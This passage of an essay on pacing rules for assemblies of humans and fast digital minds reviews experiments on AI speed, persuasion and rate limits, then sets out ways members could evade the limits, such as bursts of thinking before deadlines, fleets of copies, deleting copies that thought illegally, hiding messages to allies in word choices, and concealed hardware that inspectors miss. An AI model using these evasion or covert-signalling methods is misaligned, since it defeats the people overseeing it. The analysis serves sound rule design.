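Ten questions would fully occupy the fast mind at *k* = 10, but would leave it idle for 99% of the round at *k* = 1000.

Human members cannot follow ten debates at once, so the assembly would have to divide into committees. Ten committees of 24 could replace the single debate among 240 members. With a limit of 2,000 words per member, each committee member would have 48,000 words to read per round. That is less than half a day's work, compared with four days for a debate of the whole assembly. The drawback is that a tenth of the members would settle each question, or at least shape it before the rest vote. If humans sat on one committee and fast members on all ten, each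 fast member would also take part in ten times as many debates as each human. Giving every member the same number of committee seats would prevent this, but would leave the fast members idle again.

Parallel work increases the number of decisions per year, but a question that needs ten weeks still takes ten weeks. Some questions also depend on others. For example, an assembly can't sensibly decide how to count votes until it has decided whether copies may vote. Parallel work is most useful for a long list of separate, non-urgent questions.

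### Fast drafts and slow votes

A bolder way to save time is to let fast members debate and write proposals at full speed, then have everyone vote at fixed intervals. Between two weekly votes, drafters at *k* = 1000 would have 19 subjective years to negotiate the wording and look for flaws. The humans would read one finished text instead of following every argument that led to it. In many human institutions, specialists similarly prepare a treaty or law and a larger body approves it.

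The danger is that whoever writes the proposal also decides what the others may choose between. Suppose the law lets each digital mind make 20 copies of itself a year. The human voter in the middle prefers a limit of 50, while the drafters want 100. In a yes-or-no vote, the middle voter accepts any limit between 20 and 80, because it is closer to 50 than the present limit is. The drafters can therefore propose 79 and win. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analysed this advantage in 1978, for officials who put budgets to a public vote.

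The worse the existing situation, the more the drafters can demand. If no copying were currently legal, the same voter would accept a limit of 99. Rejecting a draft is especially harmful in an emergency, so the procedure gives fast drafters the most power when its speed is most attractive.

Letting humans amend the draft would bring the limit back towards 50, but each amendment might need another round, which would use up some of the time saved by fast drafting. Another remedy is to have groups with opposing aims write rival drafts. A group that preferred a limit of 40 could offer 45, which the middle voter would choose over 79. Humans would have to decide which groups may draft, because otherwise a single set of fast members could write several versions of the same proposal. The extra reading would be modest, since a human could read three drafts of 20,000 words each in half a day.

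## Whether equal turns or equal time give equal influence

Making fast members wait is worthwhile only if it stops them from deciding the outcome. A pacing rule gives members equal opportunity, meaning the same number of turns, words or hours, but not necessarily equal influence. A member's influence can be defined as how much the group's decision would have changed if that member had stayed silent. If two members have ten turns each, one may persuade everybody and the other nobody. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept the part of this difference that comes from better reasons. The case for a pacing rule depends on whether speed adds a further difference, and on whether equal turns or equal time would remove it.

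Nobody appears to have tested this when one mind is a thousand times faster than the other. Recent experiments with people and AI models have tested smaller parts of the question.

### When the fast get more turns

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) lets AI models act as quickly as they can. Four agents play in a world with four rooms. Three rooms hold food and the fourth is a "death room". Only one agent, the informed agent, knows which room that is. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then have 35 seconds to vote for a room. An agent alone in a food room scores two points, two agents in the same food room score one point each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. The game does not pause for slow models, so they get fewer turns and their proposals arrive later.

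In the basic version, eight models played 392 games, each as the informed agent in 49 and as an uninformed one in 147. GPT-5.6 Terra was the fastest, with a median response time of 2.4 seconds and a median of 13 turns per game. Grok 4.6 was the slowest, with medians of 8.7 seconds and four turns. Speed was only weakly related to results. The fastest model entered the death room in 33% of its uninformed games, the second fastest in 25%, the second slowest in 34% and the slowest in 39%. Informed agents got a food room to themselves in 86% to 100% of games, with no pattern by speed.

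Casey and colleagues warn that these figures compare whole models, which differ in strategy as well as speed. The game also protected slow models by accepting votes for 45 seconds after the announced deadline. An agent needed only one vote to choose a room, so four turns may have been enough.

Speed may matter more when everyone has the same information. In a separate set of games, a slower informed agent mostly hid what it knew and kept a food room to itself 80% of the time. This fell to 27% when the researchers altered the model to make it honest. They suggest that the faster agents could then act on the warning before the informed agent had secured a room.

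Larger gaps in speed can be decisive. In an informal test with the strategy game StarCraft II, an experimenter delayed the responses of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now very old language model, while the game carried on. Its responses normally took about six seconds. The model played ten games at each speed against the weakest built-in opponent. It won all ten at both its normal response time and twice that time, nine at three times, seven at four times, two at five times and none at six times. The delay did not make its decisions worse, but they came too late for it to rebuild after an attack.

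Ten games at each setting is a small sample, and the model had never trained at these speeds. A player that had might rely on automatic defences and other strategies that need few quick orders, so the disadvantage of being slow may be smaller than this test suggests. The result is still compatible with *Four Bridges*, where the slowest model took 3.6 times as long as the fastest, because the heavy losses in StarCraft began only beyond about that ratio. A human in an unregulated debate with a member at *k* = 1000 would be far past it. However, every second of inaction hurts a player in StarCraft, whereas delay hurts a slow member of a debate only if the others settle the matter before that member can reply, which synchronized rounds prevent.

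### When everyone gets the same turns

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure very close to a sealed synchronized round. Groups of 24, made up of people and AI agents, played 40 rounds. In each round, members were paired at random, and everyone saw the same abstract figure built from geometric pieces and wrote one sentence describing it. Neither partner saw the other's sentence until both had submitted. The more similar the two sentences were, the more both partners earned. The study had 127 human participants, 79 of them in the five groups below. Agreement here means the average similarity of the members' final descriptions.

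| Agents' share of the group | Agents and people | Final agreement | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 3 and 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 33.3% | 8 and 16 | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 18 and 6 | 0.725 | People |

Three agents helped the people to agree and mostly adapted to them. Eight agents, a third of the group, influenced people more than people influenced them, and agreement fell because neither side fully adapted to the other. With 18 agents the group agreed again, but it adopted the agents' way of describing things. The group with three agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 listed triangles and squares. The people in the group with 18 agents were also less satisfied with their group's description.

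Chen and colleagues also gave each side a score for being first to spread the words and ideas that lasted. The score adjusts for the size of each side, so 50% means that the average agent and the average person contributed equally. When agents made up a third of the group, they scored 60.7% for words, or about one and a half times as much per head as people. They scored about 36% for ideas, going by the ratio the paper reports, so the average person still contributed more. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, they scored 100% for ideas.

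None of this influence came from extra turns, longer texts or quicker replies. The agents all ran on one model, so they described the figure in similar ways from the start, and they changed their wording less than people did. When the researchers told agents in another group to keep their own wording, the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words more than doubled. A set of copies could probably gain influence in the same way in an assembly that gave each copy a seat. If the eight agents had shared one seat, they would have held one of 17 seats.

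The thresholds are rough because, judging by the participant numbers, there seems to have been only one group at each share, and the last group had six people. Every group also described the same figure. Members earned money for agreeing, and no description was wrong. But people in a moral debate have reasons to hold out, so the agents might need a larger share or better arguments to win them over.

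Matching the pace of replies leaves other differences in place. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), 1,395 people bid in live auctions against each other or against AI agents. Two players raised their bids for a 100-point prize. The higher bidder won it, but both paid what they had bid. The researchers trained the agents to respond at roughly human speed, though their median response time was 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.68 for people. Yet the typical closing price was 9.3 points lower against an agent. Both players finished with a profit in 14.9% of human pairs but only 5.1% of pairs with an agent. The speed of an opponent's last bid made no detectable difference to whether people kept bidding.

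What people believed about their opponent did affect the price. Telling people that their opponent was or might be human raised the typical price by 6.7 points, and telling them that it might be a machine trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8, whichever opponent they actually faced. An auction contains no arguments, so these numbers are a poor guide to the size of such effects in a debate. But Chen and colleagues also found that people were less willing to adopt a sentence from a partner they took for an AI, except in the group where agents were the large majority. An assembly's decision about whether to reveal which members are digital may therefore shift influence even if it does not change the pace.

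### Length and delay in persuasion

Persuasion experiments measure influence more directly, by asking people for their views before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's minds on ten British policy issues. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In each conversation, the two sides took strict turns for two to ten exchanges. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters on a 100-point scale.

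Both sides took the same number of turns, but an AI reply averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. For a second experiment, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters on the AI that had beaten them. In some conversations, they also limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply.

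| Persuader in the second experiment | Words per reply | Delay per reply | Exchanges | Approximate shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 second | 6.5 | 13.8 points |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | 9.7 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | 9.7 points |

The limits removed the AI's entire advantage over the coached debaters. This is the closest to a direct test of a pacing rule, and it supports limits on speaking. Like the delay on DeepMind's AI referee, the 92-second delay only held back a reply the model could have sent at once, so the AI did not have to think more slowly for the two sides to tie.

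However, the debaters who tied with the AI were among the best in the world. In the first experiment, randomly chosen members of the public had shifted opinions by 4.7 points, about half as much as the AI did under its limits. If an assembly of ordinary people imposed the same word limit and delay on everyone, its AI members could still be twice as persuasive as the rest. The limits also didn't match the AI to the debaters exactly, because conversations with the limited AI ran longer and it delivered about 350 words in total, compared with the debaters' 280. The researchers changed length and delay together, so it is unclear which of the two mattered.

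Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends on the amount of information. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. This is a correlation, but it gives an assembly a reason besides politeness and reading time to limit how much participants say, since it is hard to argue that someone who gains influence by making more claims than anyone can check has given better reasons.

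*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) seems to contradict this. In two experiments with 2,193 American adults, an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Asking the AI to be brief cut its text from 1,226 words per conversation to 588. Belief fell by 13.8 points on a 100-point scale with the brief version and by 10.9 with the full-length one. Brevity did not visibly weaken the effect, though the test could reliably detect only a loss of more than about half of it. Removing evidence and reasoned argument reduced the fall in belief to 3.8 points.

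The two studies are easier to reconcile if we count claims instead of words. The brief AI in the conspiracy study still made about 18 claims per conversation, down from 26, whereas the limits in the policy study removed two-thirds of the claims. A cap may change little if writers can meet it by cutting padding, but a tighter one makes them drop arguments. Additional words also have diminishing returns. The AI under limits wrote less than a fifth as many words as the unlimited AI but kept about 70% of its effect.

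Sealed rounds would also weaken a persuader by replacing conversation with prepared texts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Costello and colleagues found a smaller gap in their conspiracy study, where a single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. These figures suggest that an AI loses between a fifth and a third of its effect without the back-and-forth. The loss could be larger in an assembly, because a text for 240 members cannot be tailored to one reader's reasons, as the message in the conspiracy study was.

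Long exposure to an argument has little effect if people are not paying attention to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

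The subject may not have come up often, so the experiment does not compare equal amounts of argument. But it suggests that a fast member would gain little from hints dropped between rounds and much more from texts that members sit down to read. The small effect of covert argument should not reassure an assembly, because a debate is meant to make members pay attention to each other's arguments.

### What extra thinking time adds

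Equal-time rules are based on the assumption that more thinking produces better or more persuasive contributions. *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) tested this on a very small scale. One hundred online workers had between one and five minutes to write an opinion on the four-day working week. Two coders counted the distinct arguments in each text and assessed the variety of perspectives.

| Minutes allowed | Words | Arguments | Perspectives |
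|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 47 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 71 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 74 | 3.39 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 77 | 3.35 | 3.25 |

The gains levelled off after about three minutes. The study concludes that four minutes is best and that quality declines beyond it, but the drop at five minutes is tiny and, with about 20 people per group, could easily be chance. The time also included reading and typing. People who had one minute to write at least 30 words spent most of it typing, so the early gains are not all due to thought. People who finished early had to wait for the submit button to appear, so the later minutes were not all spent thinking.

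The study finds that a logarithmic curve fits the averages better than a straight line. For the number of arguments, a curve through the five averages is roughly

arguments = 1.85 + 1.05 × ln(*t*)

where *t* is the time in minutes. Each doubling of the time then adds about 0.7 of an argument. If the curve continued indefinitely, a thousand times as much thinking would raise the total from 3.3 arguments at four minutes to 10.6 at 4,000 minutes, or about three times as many. Nothing in the data justifies stretching the curve that far, and a plateau would mean even smaller gains. The calculation does show that a speed ratio of 1000 need not produce anything like a thousand times as many arguments.

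A second piece of evidence is that more preparation did little for the coached debaters, who were already experts and still wrote short replies at human speed. Between the two experiments, their paid research and study time rose from about 8 hours to 16, and their live practice from 1.5 hours to 7. They also saw how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be chance.

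### From minutes to a ratio of 1000

In writing speed, the policy conversations already came close to the speeds at issue. The unlimited AI produced at least 294 words per second of delay, more than 500 times the debaters' rate of about 0.57. But it used less than a second for each of its six or seven replies, while a mind at *k* = 1000 could do nearly ten days of thinking in the conversations' median length of 14 minutes. The experiment therefore shows that a word limit and a delay can cancel the advantage of very fast writing over skilled opponents, but it did not test 19 years of preparation for a single text.

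The effects of persuasion also faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. An assembly could therefore leave a month between the last contribution and the vote, though members might forget good arguments along with bad ones. Fading would help less during the debate itself, because a member can argue its case again every week for ten rounds. None of these experiments shows whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate.

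In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects in such studies have not appeared in the real world. People outside a study can ignore a chatbot or never encounter one. Assembly members are more like the paid participants, since they have agreed to read what the others write. But unlike those participants, they would also read replies from the other side, which should reduce the effect of any one persuader.

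The results apply best to limits on speaking, because a human reads the same number of words whether the author runs at *k* = 10 or *k* = 1000, but they apply poorly to limits on thinking. A useful experiment would fix the number of turns, the length of each text and the delay, and vary only how long an AI prepares, from a second to several weeks of computing. Caps and sealed rounds would probably be enough if persuasiveness levelled off within minutes. If it kept rising, influence would become more unequal even with equal turns, and the case for a subjective-time budget would be much stronger.

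## How participants could evade the limits

A pacing rule changes the outcome only if members follow it, and those who would gain most from extra thinking have the most reason to break it. Because a faster mind is most valuable in important negotiations, as Hanson argues, members are most tempted to break a speed limit in the debates where a fair result matters most.

### When evasion pays

Let *G* be what a member gains by evading a rule, *p* the chance that the assembly detects it, and *F* the penalty. For a member who cares only about the result, evasion pays when

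*G* > *p* × *F*

Suppose that winning a vote is worth $10 million to a member and that the assembly detects one evasion in ten. The penalty then has to exceed $100 million. If the member owns only $50 million, no fine is large enough, and the assembly has to raise the chance of detection above 20%. Because the penalty needed rises with the stakes, a fixed penalty that works in a debate about parking will fail in a debate about who may settle other stars. Expulsion is also a weak threat when the assembly is about to make its last important decision.

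A member can lower the risk of being caught by breaking the rule only in the decisive round. With a 10% chance of detection in each round, a member who breaks the rule in all ten rounds has a 65% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 10% for a member who breaks it once. A digital member could also have a copy do the forbidden thinking and then delete the copy, so the penalty has to apply to the original.

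### Six routes around a rule

| Route | Rule it defeats | What it could yield at *k* = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking between rounds | A common clock that runs only during sessions | Up to 19 years of preparation in a week |
| Bursts within an average | Throttling measured over a long period | A week's allowance of thought in ten minutes |
| Denser messages | Caps on the number or length of contributions | More claims per word, or hidden messages to allies |
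| Extra copies | Caps and budgets for each member | A full allowance for every copy that passes as a separate mind |
| Borrowed allowances | Subjective-time budgets | Conclusions that another mind reached on its own time |
| Misreported speed | Common clocks, budgets and speed-weighted votes | Twice the permitted thought, if the member declares *k* = 500 |

Chess programs routinely think during an opponent's turn, a practice programmers call pondering. The program guesses the opponent's most likely move and starts working out its response while the opponent's clock runs. If the guess is right, it can respond almost at once. A debater at *k* = 1000 could ponder far more broadly, spending a subjective week on each of 1,000 possible replies from its opponent during one calendar week. This is allowed if the assembly limits only speaking, but it is evasion if a budget is supposed to cover all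 thinking about the question.

A participant could hide a message to an ally in the wording of a text, even if the rules forbid private contact. If a 2,000-word text has 200 places where either of two words would do, those choices can encode 200 bits, or about 25 typed characters. That is enough to indicate which of many prearranged plans the ally should follow. The chair could have a neutral system reword every text before publication, but this might damage a carefully made argument.

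A ban on trading hours is not enough to stop members from borrowing thinking time. A member can ask a mind outside the assembly to study the question for a subjective century and send back a two-page memo. Reading it takes only a few minutes of the member's budget, so even a perfectly accurate meter on the member would show no violation. Humans can do this too. If the budget applies only to digital members, the rules set no limit on how much thinking a human member can get from a fast AI assistant.

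### AlphaStar's bursts

DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar shows how much a fast player can do while keeping its average speed within a limit. In December 2018 it beat the professional players Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. Professionals make more than 300 actions per minute, according to Scientific American. DeepMind based AlphaStar's limits on human play and applied them over four periods. The software ignored any actions that exceeded the limits.

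| Period | Limit, in actions per minute | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

AlphaStar's limits let it act for five seconds at twice the rate it could keep up for a minute. They would even have allowed it to take all 50 actions permitted in those five seconds within a single second.

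DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the program averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 and 678 for the human players MaNa and TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than either player's.

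Critics thought the averages hid bursts of very fast play. Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose analysis Boing Boing reported, argued that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind most likely knew its limits had failed to prevent this. He suspected the training data was the cause. AlphaStar first learned from recordings of human games, and human players click much more often than they need to. If the program could not unlearn the habit, a strict limit would have left it too few useful actions. A loose limit let it play well, but also let it use the whole allowance for precise orders during a battle. His explanation of DeepMind's reasons was a guess, but the bursts are visible in recordings of AlphaStar's games.

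Korzekwa (2019) examined those recordings in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar looked slower on every simple measure. It averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds reached a rate of 495 to MaNa's 615. But MaNa peaked early in the game, while switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders, whereas AlphaStar peaked during the battle that probably decided the game.

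Korzekwa also looked at 15 games between professionals. The players' five-second peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and Korzekwa could not confidently identify any human who had exceeded 450 when counting only useful combat orders. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that critics were too sure of this.

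The uncertainty comes from what counts as an "action". A player who holds down one key can register dozens of actions in a moment, while a precise order to a single unit registers as only one. Korzekwa tried adding pointless clicks to a game against the built-in opponent, and his action rate rose from 50 to 130, but the result was about the same. He also had to judge by eye which moments counted as combat. An assembly that counted words, messages or computing steps would have the same trouble telling useful work from padding.

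In a comment on the LessWrong version of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player considered the whole argument about click rates misguided, because skill at StarCraft means working out the right actions very quickly. That objection is good for a game that rewards quick decisions, but much weaker for a moral debate, where members want the best argument and have no reason to prefer the one that arrived first.

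DeepMind tightened the limits before AlphaStar played anonymously against the public in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a maximum of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. This was 56% below the five-second allowance in the 2018 matches, but only 12% below the one-minute allowance. The comparison is rough because the new limit did not count duplicates, but the main change was to the limit on short bursts. The program also had to move a camera around the map, as humans do. It still ranked above 99.8% of active players.

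In a simplified training setup, halving the new limit lowered the program's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411, possibly because the program spent its training on fine control of units instead of learning varied strategies. So a tight limit on bursts may barely weaken a fast participant. Vinyals and colleagues admit that no idea of fairness for such matches is universally accepted. They developed the conditions with professional players and the game's publisher, and TLO called the result very fair, though he co-authored the paper.

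AlphaStar stayed within the 2018 limits, and no one had to intend to evade them. Training rewarded winning, and using the allowance in battle won games. A digital member trained to win debates could similarly learn to exploit gaps in a pacing rule. If an assembly allows seven subjective days of thinking per week, a member at *k* = 1000 can use them all in the ten minutes before a deadline. A second limit of eight subjective hours in any one hour of real time would spread the same thinking over at least 21 hours.

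### Moltbook's fleets of agents

DeepMind ran AlphaStar itself and knew which program it was limiting, but Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had to limit agents run by strangers. According to ClawHub's *moltbook*, a copy of the site's instructions stored in March 2026, each agent could post once every 30 minutes and comment once every 20 seconds, up to 50 comments a day. The site applied these limits separately to each API key, the password an agent's software uses to connect.

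Operators could get around such limits by running more agents. The security company Wiz gained access to the site's database on 31 January through a configuration error. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Under the limits in the March copy, an owner with 88 agents could make 4,224 posts and 4,400 comments a day without any agent breaking a rule.

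Accounts of Moltbook's limits conflict. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, wrote that nothing prevented one operator from posting thousands of times a minute, and that one human account could control hundreds of agents. But Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared saved copies of the site's instructions and dated a limit of 100 comments a day to 31 January, a week before Li's paper. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) gives a limit of about 100 requests per minute on a program's traffic with the server, not specifically on posts. Wiz found "no rate limiting" on registering new agents.

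Much of the disagreement therefore comes from different dates and different kinds of limit. It is still unclear whether the site enforced its written rules, since saved instructions show only what it told agents to do. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 2.2 million comments on one day in early February. If the limit of 100 held, at least 22,000 agents must have been active that day, and more if any of them stayed below the limit. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) found coordinated campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Weak enforcement, large fleets of agents or both could explain these numbers.

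The sources also disagree about the fleets. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Li found that four accounts in an earlier sample produced 32% of all comments, in a coordinated pattern with 12-second gaps. The one-agent finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the site's instructions allowed only one agent per X account, so someone who wanted ten agents could open ten X accounts and appear in the data as ten owners. About 71% of the linked accounts had no biography and only the default picture, which is consistent with throwaway accounts but doesn't prove that they were throwaways. Wiz's count also covered every registered agent, including those without a linked X account.

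On 8 February, Moltbook introduced stricter limits for an agent's first 24 hours, including a maximum of three posts and 20 comments. Average first-day activity fell by 88%, from about 33 actions per agent to four. Almost all of the reduction was in comments, while posts per new agent fell only from 3.78 to 3.57. That average is still above the stated maximum, so either enforcement was incomplete or the researchers measured the first day differently from the site. As at STOC, a limit on each participant did not limit the total. The number of new agents rose from 24,478 in the week before to 68,629 in the week after, so their first-day posts rose from about 93,000 to 245,000, although an outage of nearly two days had reduced the earlier figure.

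Moltbook later required agents to solve a disguised arithmetic puzzle before a post became visible. In the following week, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, though the site had also relaxed its rules on following other agents. A puzzle can check whether a participant can read it, but not whether one person runs a hundred participants. An assembly would need a register that links each member to a person, or to an original mind and all its copies.

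Moltbook is better evidence about what it takes to multiply accounts than about how much influence those accounts gain. There, 97.3% of comments received no upvotes from other agents, and most conversations ended without any reply to a reply. A fleet of accounts would have much more influence in an assembly that gave every member a vote or a guaranteed share of everyone's reading time.

### Inspecting the hardware

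Fast thinking leaves less evidence than extra posts do. Since a fast mind can delay its replies, someone has to examine the machine.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. They are concerned more with safety than with fair debate, because without monitoring, someone could imprison, mistreat or murder a digital mind unseen. If society builds a monitoring system for this purpose, an assembly could also use it to check how fast its participants are running, with little extra effort.

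Occasional inspections would not be enough. At *k* = 1000, a member with a budget of 100 subjective hours needs only six extra minutes to use twice that amount. An inspector who checks the machine at one random moment every hour has a 10% chance of catching this, and one who checks once a day has about a 0.4% chance. A tamper-resistant counter inside the processor could keep a continuous record. An electricity meter would be cheaper, but in a data centre that serves many customers it would show how much computing took place, not who had done the thinking.

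These methods cover only machines the inspectors know about. A hidden computer doesn't have to be very fast, since a mind at *k* = 10 can think for an extra 100 hours in ten hours of calendar time. To prevent this, officials would have to track every suitable processor from the factory onwards, which would be a lot of work to keep a debate fair.

Members might also refuse to let an inspector read their minds. Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that forgets what it has seen to solve this problem, and add that its source code might be public so that everyone could verify how it works. For an assembly, the inspector could report only yes or no on whether the member had exceeded its budget, which would leave it almost no room to leak anything else.

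Such an inspection needs more than public code. The member must be sure that the inspector loses its memories, and the assembly must be sure that the member has not altered the inspector or shown it a simulated computer instead of the real one. Both sides would have to trust the hardware that runs the inspector, perhaps because each helped build it.

Bostrom and Shulman also warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Encrypted computation might conceal what a mind was thinking about, but an inspector with access to the processor could still see how long it had been running, and the sealed workspace requires only that check. However, a member could evade the limit by thinking for a century after the question was announced and only then making the copy that goes inside. To prevent this, the copy would have to come from a state saved before the announcement.

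### Proof of a minimum and proof of a maximum

Members who distrust inspectors might prefer a mathematical proof. The nearest existing tool is the verifiable delay function, which the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch defined in 2018. It is a calculation that takes a set number of steps, even for someone with many processors, but whose answer anyone can check quickly. One common design starts with a number *x*, squares it *T* times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by a large number *N*:

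*y* = *x*^(2^*T*) mod *N*

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so multiple processors cannot split the work. *N* is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who knew those primes could take a shortcut, so the designers have to keep them secret from everyone or destroy them. The machine produces the answer, *y*, and a short proof that lets others confirm it without repeating all the squarings.

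A valid answer proves that someone ran at least *T* steps in sequence, assuming nobody has found a shortcut. A subjective-time budget requires proof that a member did no more than a certain amount of thinking. The delay function can't provide this, because a member could run it on one processor while thinking for a century on another, and the proof would be the same.

Delay functions could still protect the selection of speakers if the chair chooses them by lot. Each member can submit a random number, and a delay function can turn the combined numbers into the result of the draw. As long as the fastest available machine takes longer than the submission period to run the function, the last member to submit can't work out which number would favour it.

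The assembly could use proofs of work to cap a member's thinking if it knew all of the member's hardware. It could require the member to fill 99.9% of that hardware's capacity with calculations that others can check, leaving at most 0.1% for thinking. A single delay function occupies only one processor, so the member would have to run many calculations at once, which would waste nearly all of the machine's electricity. One undeclared computer would be enough to evade the cap.

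Because detection is so uncertain, an assembly may do better to reduce what members can gain by evading the limits. It could hold a new vote if someone proves within a year that a member on the winning side exceeded its budget. Losing members would have a reason to fabricate evidence, so an independent panel would have to examine each claim. A new vote could repeal a law on copying, for example, but would not help after an irreversible decision, where evaders have the most to gain.

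## Whose clock should set the deadlines

Even if every member obeys the rules, someone has to decide when a round ends. A week is 19 years for a member at *k* = 1000 and a few free evenings for a human with a job, so any calendar deadline suits some members better than others, even if it looks neutral.

### Why the assembly needs a clock

Suppose 120 members have voted for a proposal, 119 have voted against it, and one has not answered. If the last member is still thinking, the vote could end in a tie. If that member has left, there is no point in waiting. The others can't tell which is true, because in both cases they have received nothing.

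Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no procedure can get round this difficulty under certain conditions. They considered a group of computers that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one value. Every computer follows fixed rules and every message eventually arrives, but one computer may stop without warning. Computers and messages may be arbitrarily slow, and no computer has a clock it could use to decide when to stop waiting. Under these conditions, any procedure that can produce either value, and never produces conflicting decisions, might run forever without deciding.

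The proof has two steps. Call the group "undecided" while both results are still possible.

1. *Some starting position is undecided.* If none were, the starting values alone would fix every result. Changing those values one computer at a time would then flip the result at some single change. But suppose the computer whose value changed stops before it sends anything. The others see the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.
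2. *Delays can keep the group undecided.* If they couldn't, everything would at some point depend on a single step. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, explains that this step comes down to which of two messages reaches one computer first. If that computer stops, the rest can't tell which came first, so they can't decide differently in the two cases.

The result applies only loosely to an assembly. *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) stresses that it is a theorem about one model of computing, not a physical law, and Fischer and colleagues themselves say agreement is still possible in practice. People don't follow fixed rules, and an assembly with a reliable chair and a calendar can close the vote. The theorem also concerns what a procedure can guarantee in the worst case, which may be very unlikely.

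Some kinds of agreement need no clock. Fischer and colleagues give a procedure that works if a majority is present at the start and nobody drops out later, even if no one knows in advance who is missing. In an assembly of 240, each member would first wait to hear from 120 others. Lynch and several co-authors showed that computers can agree *approximately* on a number without a clock by repeatedly discarding the most extreme values and averaging the rest. An assembly could use this method to set a limit on copying, within a small margin, but not to settle a yes-or-no question. A quorum needs no clock either, but as the earlier example showed, it can leave out nearly all the humans.

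*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways computer scientists have gotten around the theorem: random choices, timing assumptions, devices that detect failures, and stronger forms of synchronization. A deadline belongs with the timing assumptions. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, call a system synchronous if it has known limits on message delays and on how much faster one processor can be than another. If an assembly knows that its fastest member runs at *k* = 1000 and its slowest at *k* = 1, it can work out how long the slowest needs. Their procedure never risks conflicting decisions to finish sooner. If an attempt fails to gather a majority, the computers try again. An assembly could likewise hold another round when too few members take part, instead of letting those present decide.

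None of this settles how long a deadline should be. A deadline of one hour, for example, would treat every sleeping human as absent.

### Five clocks

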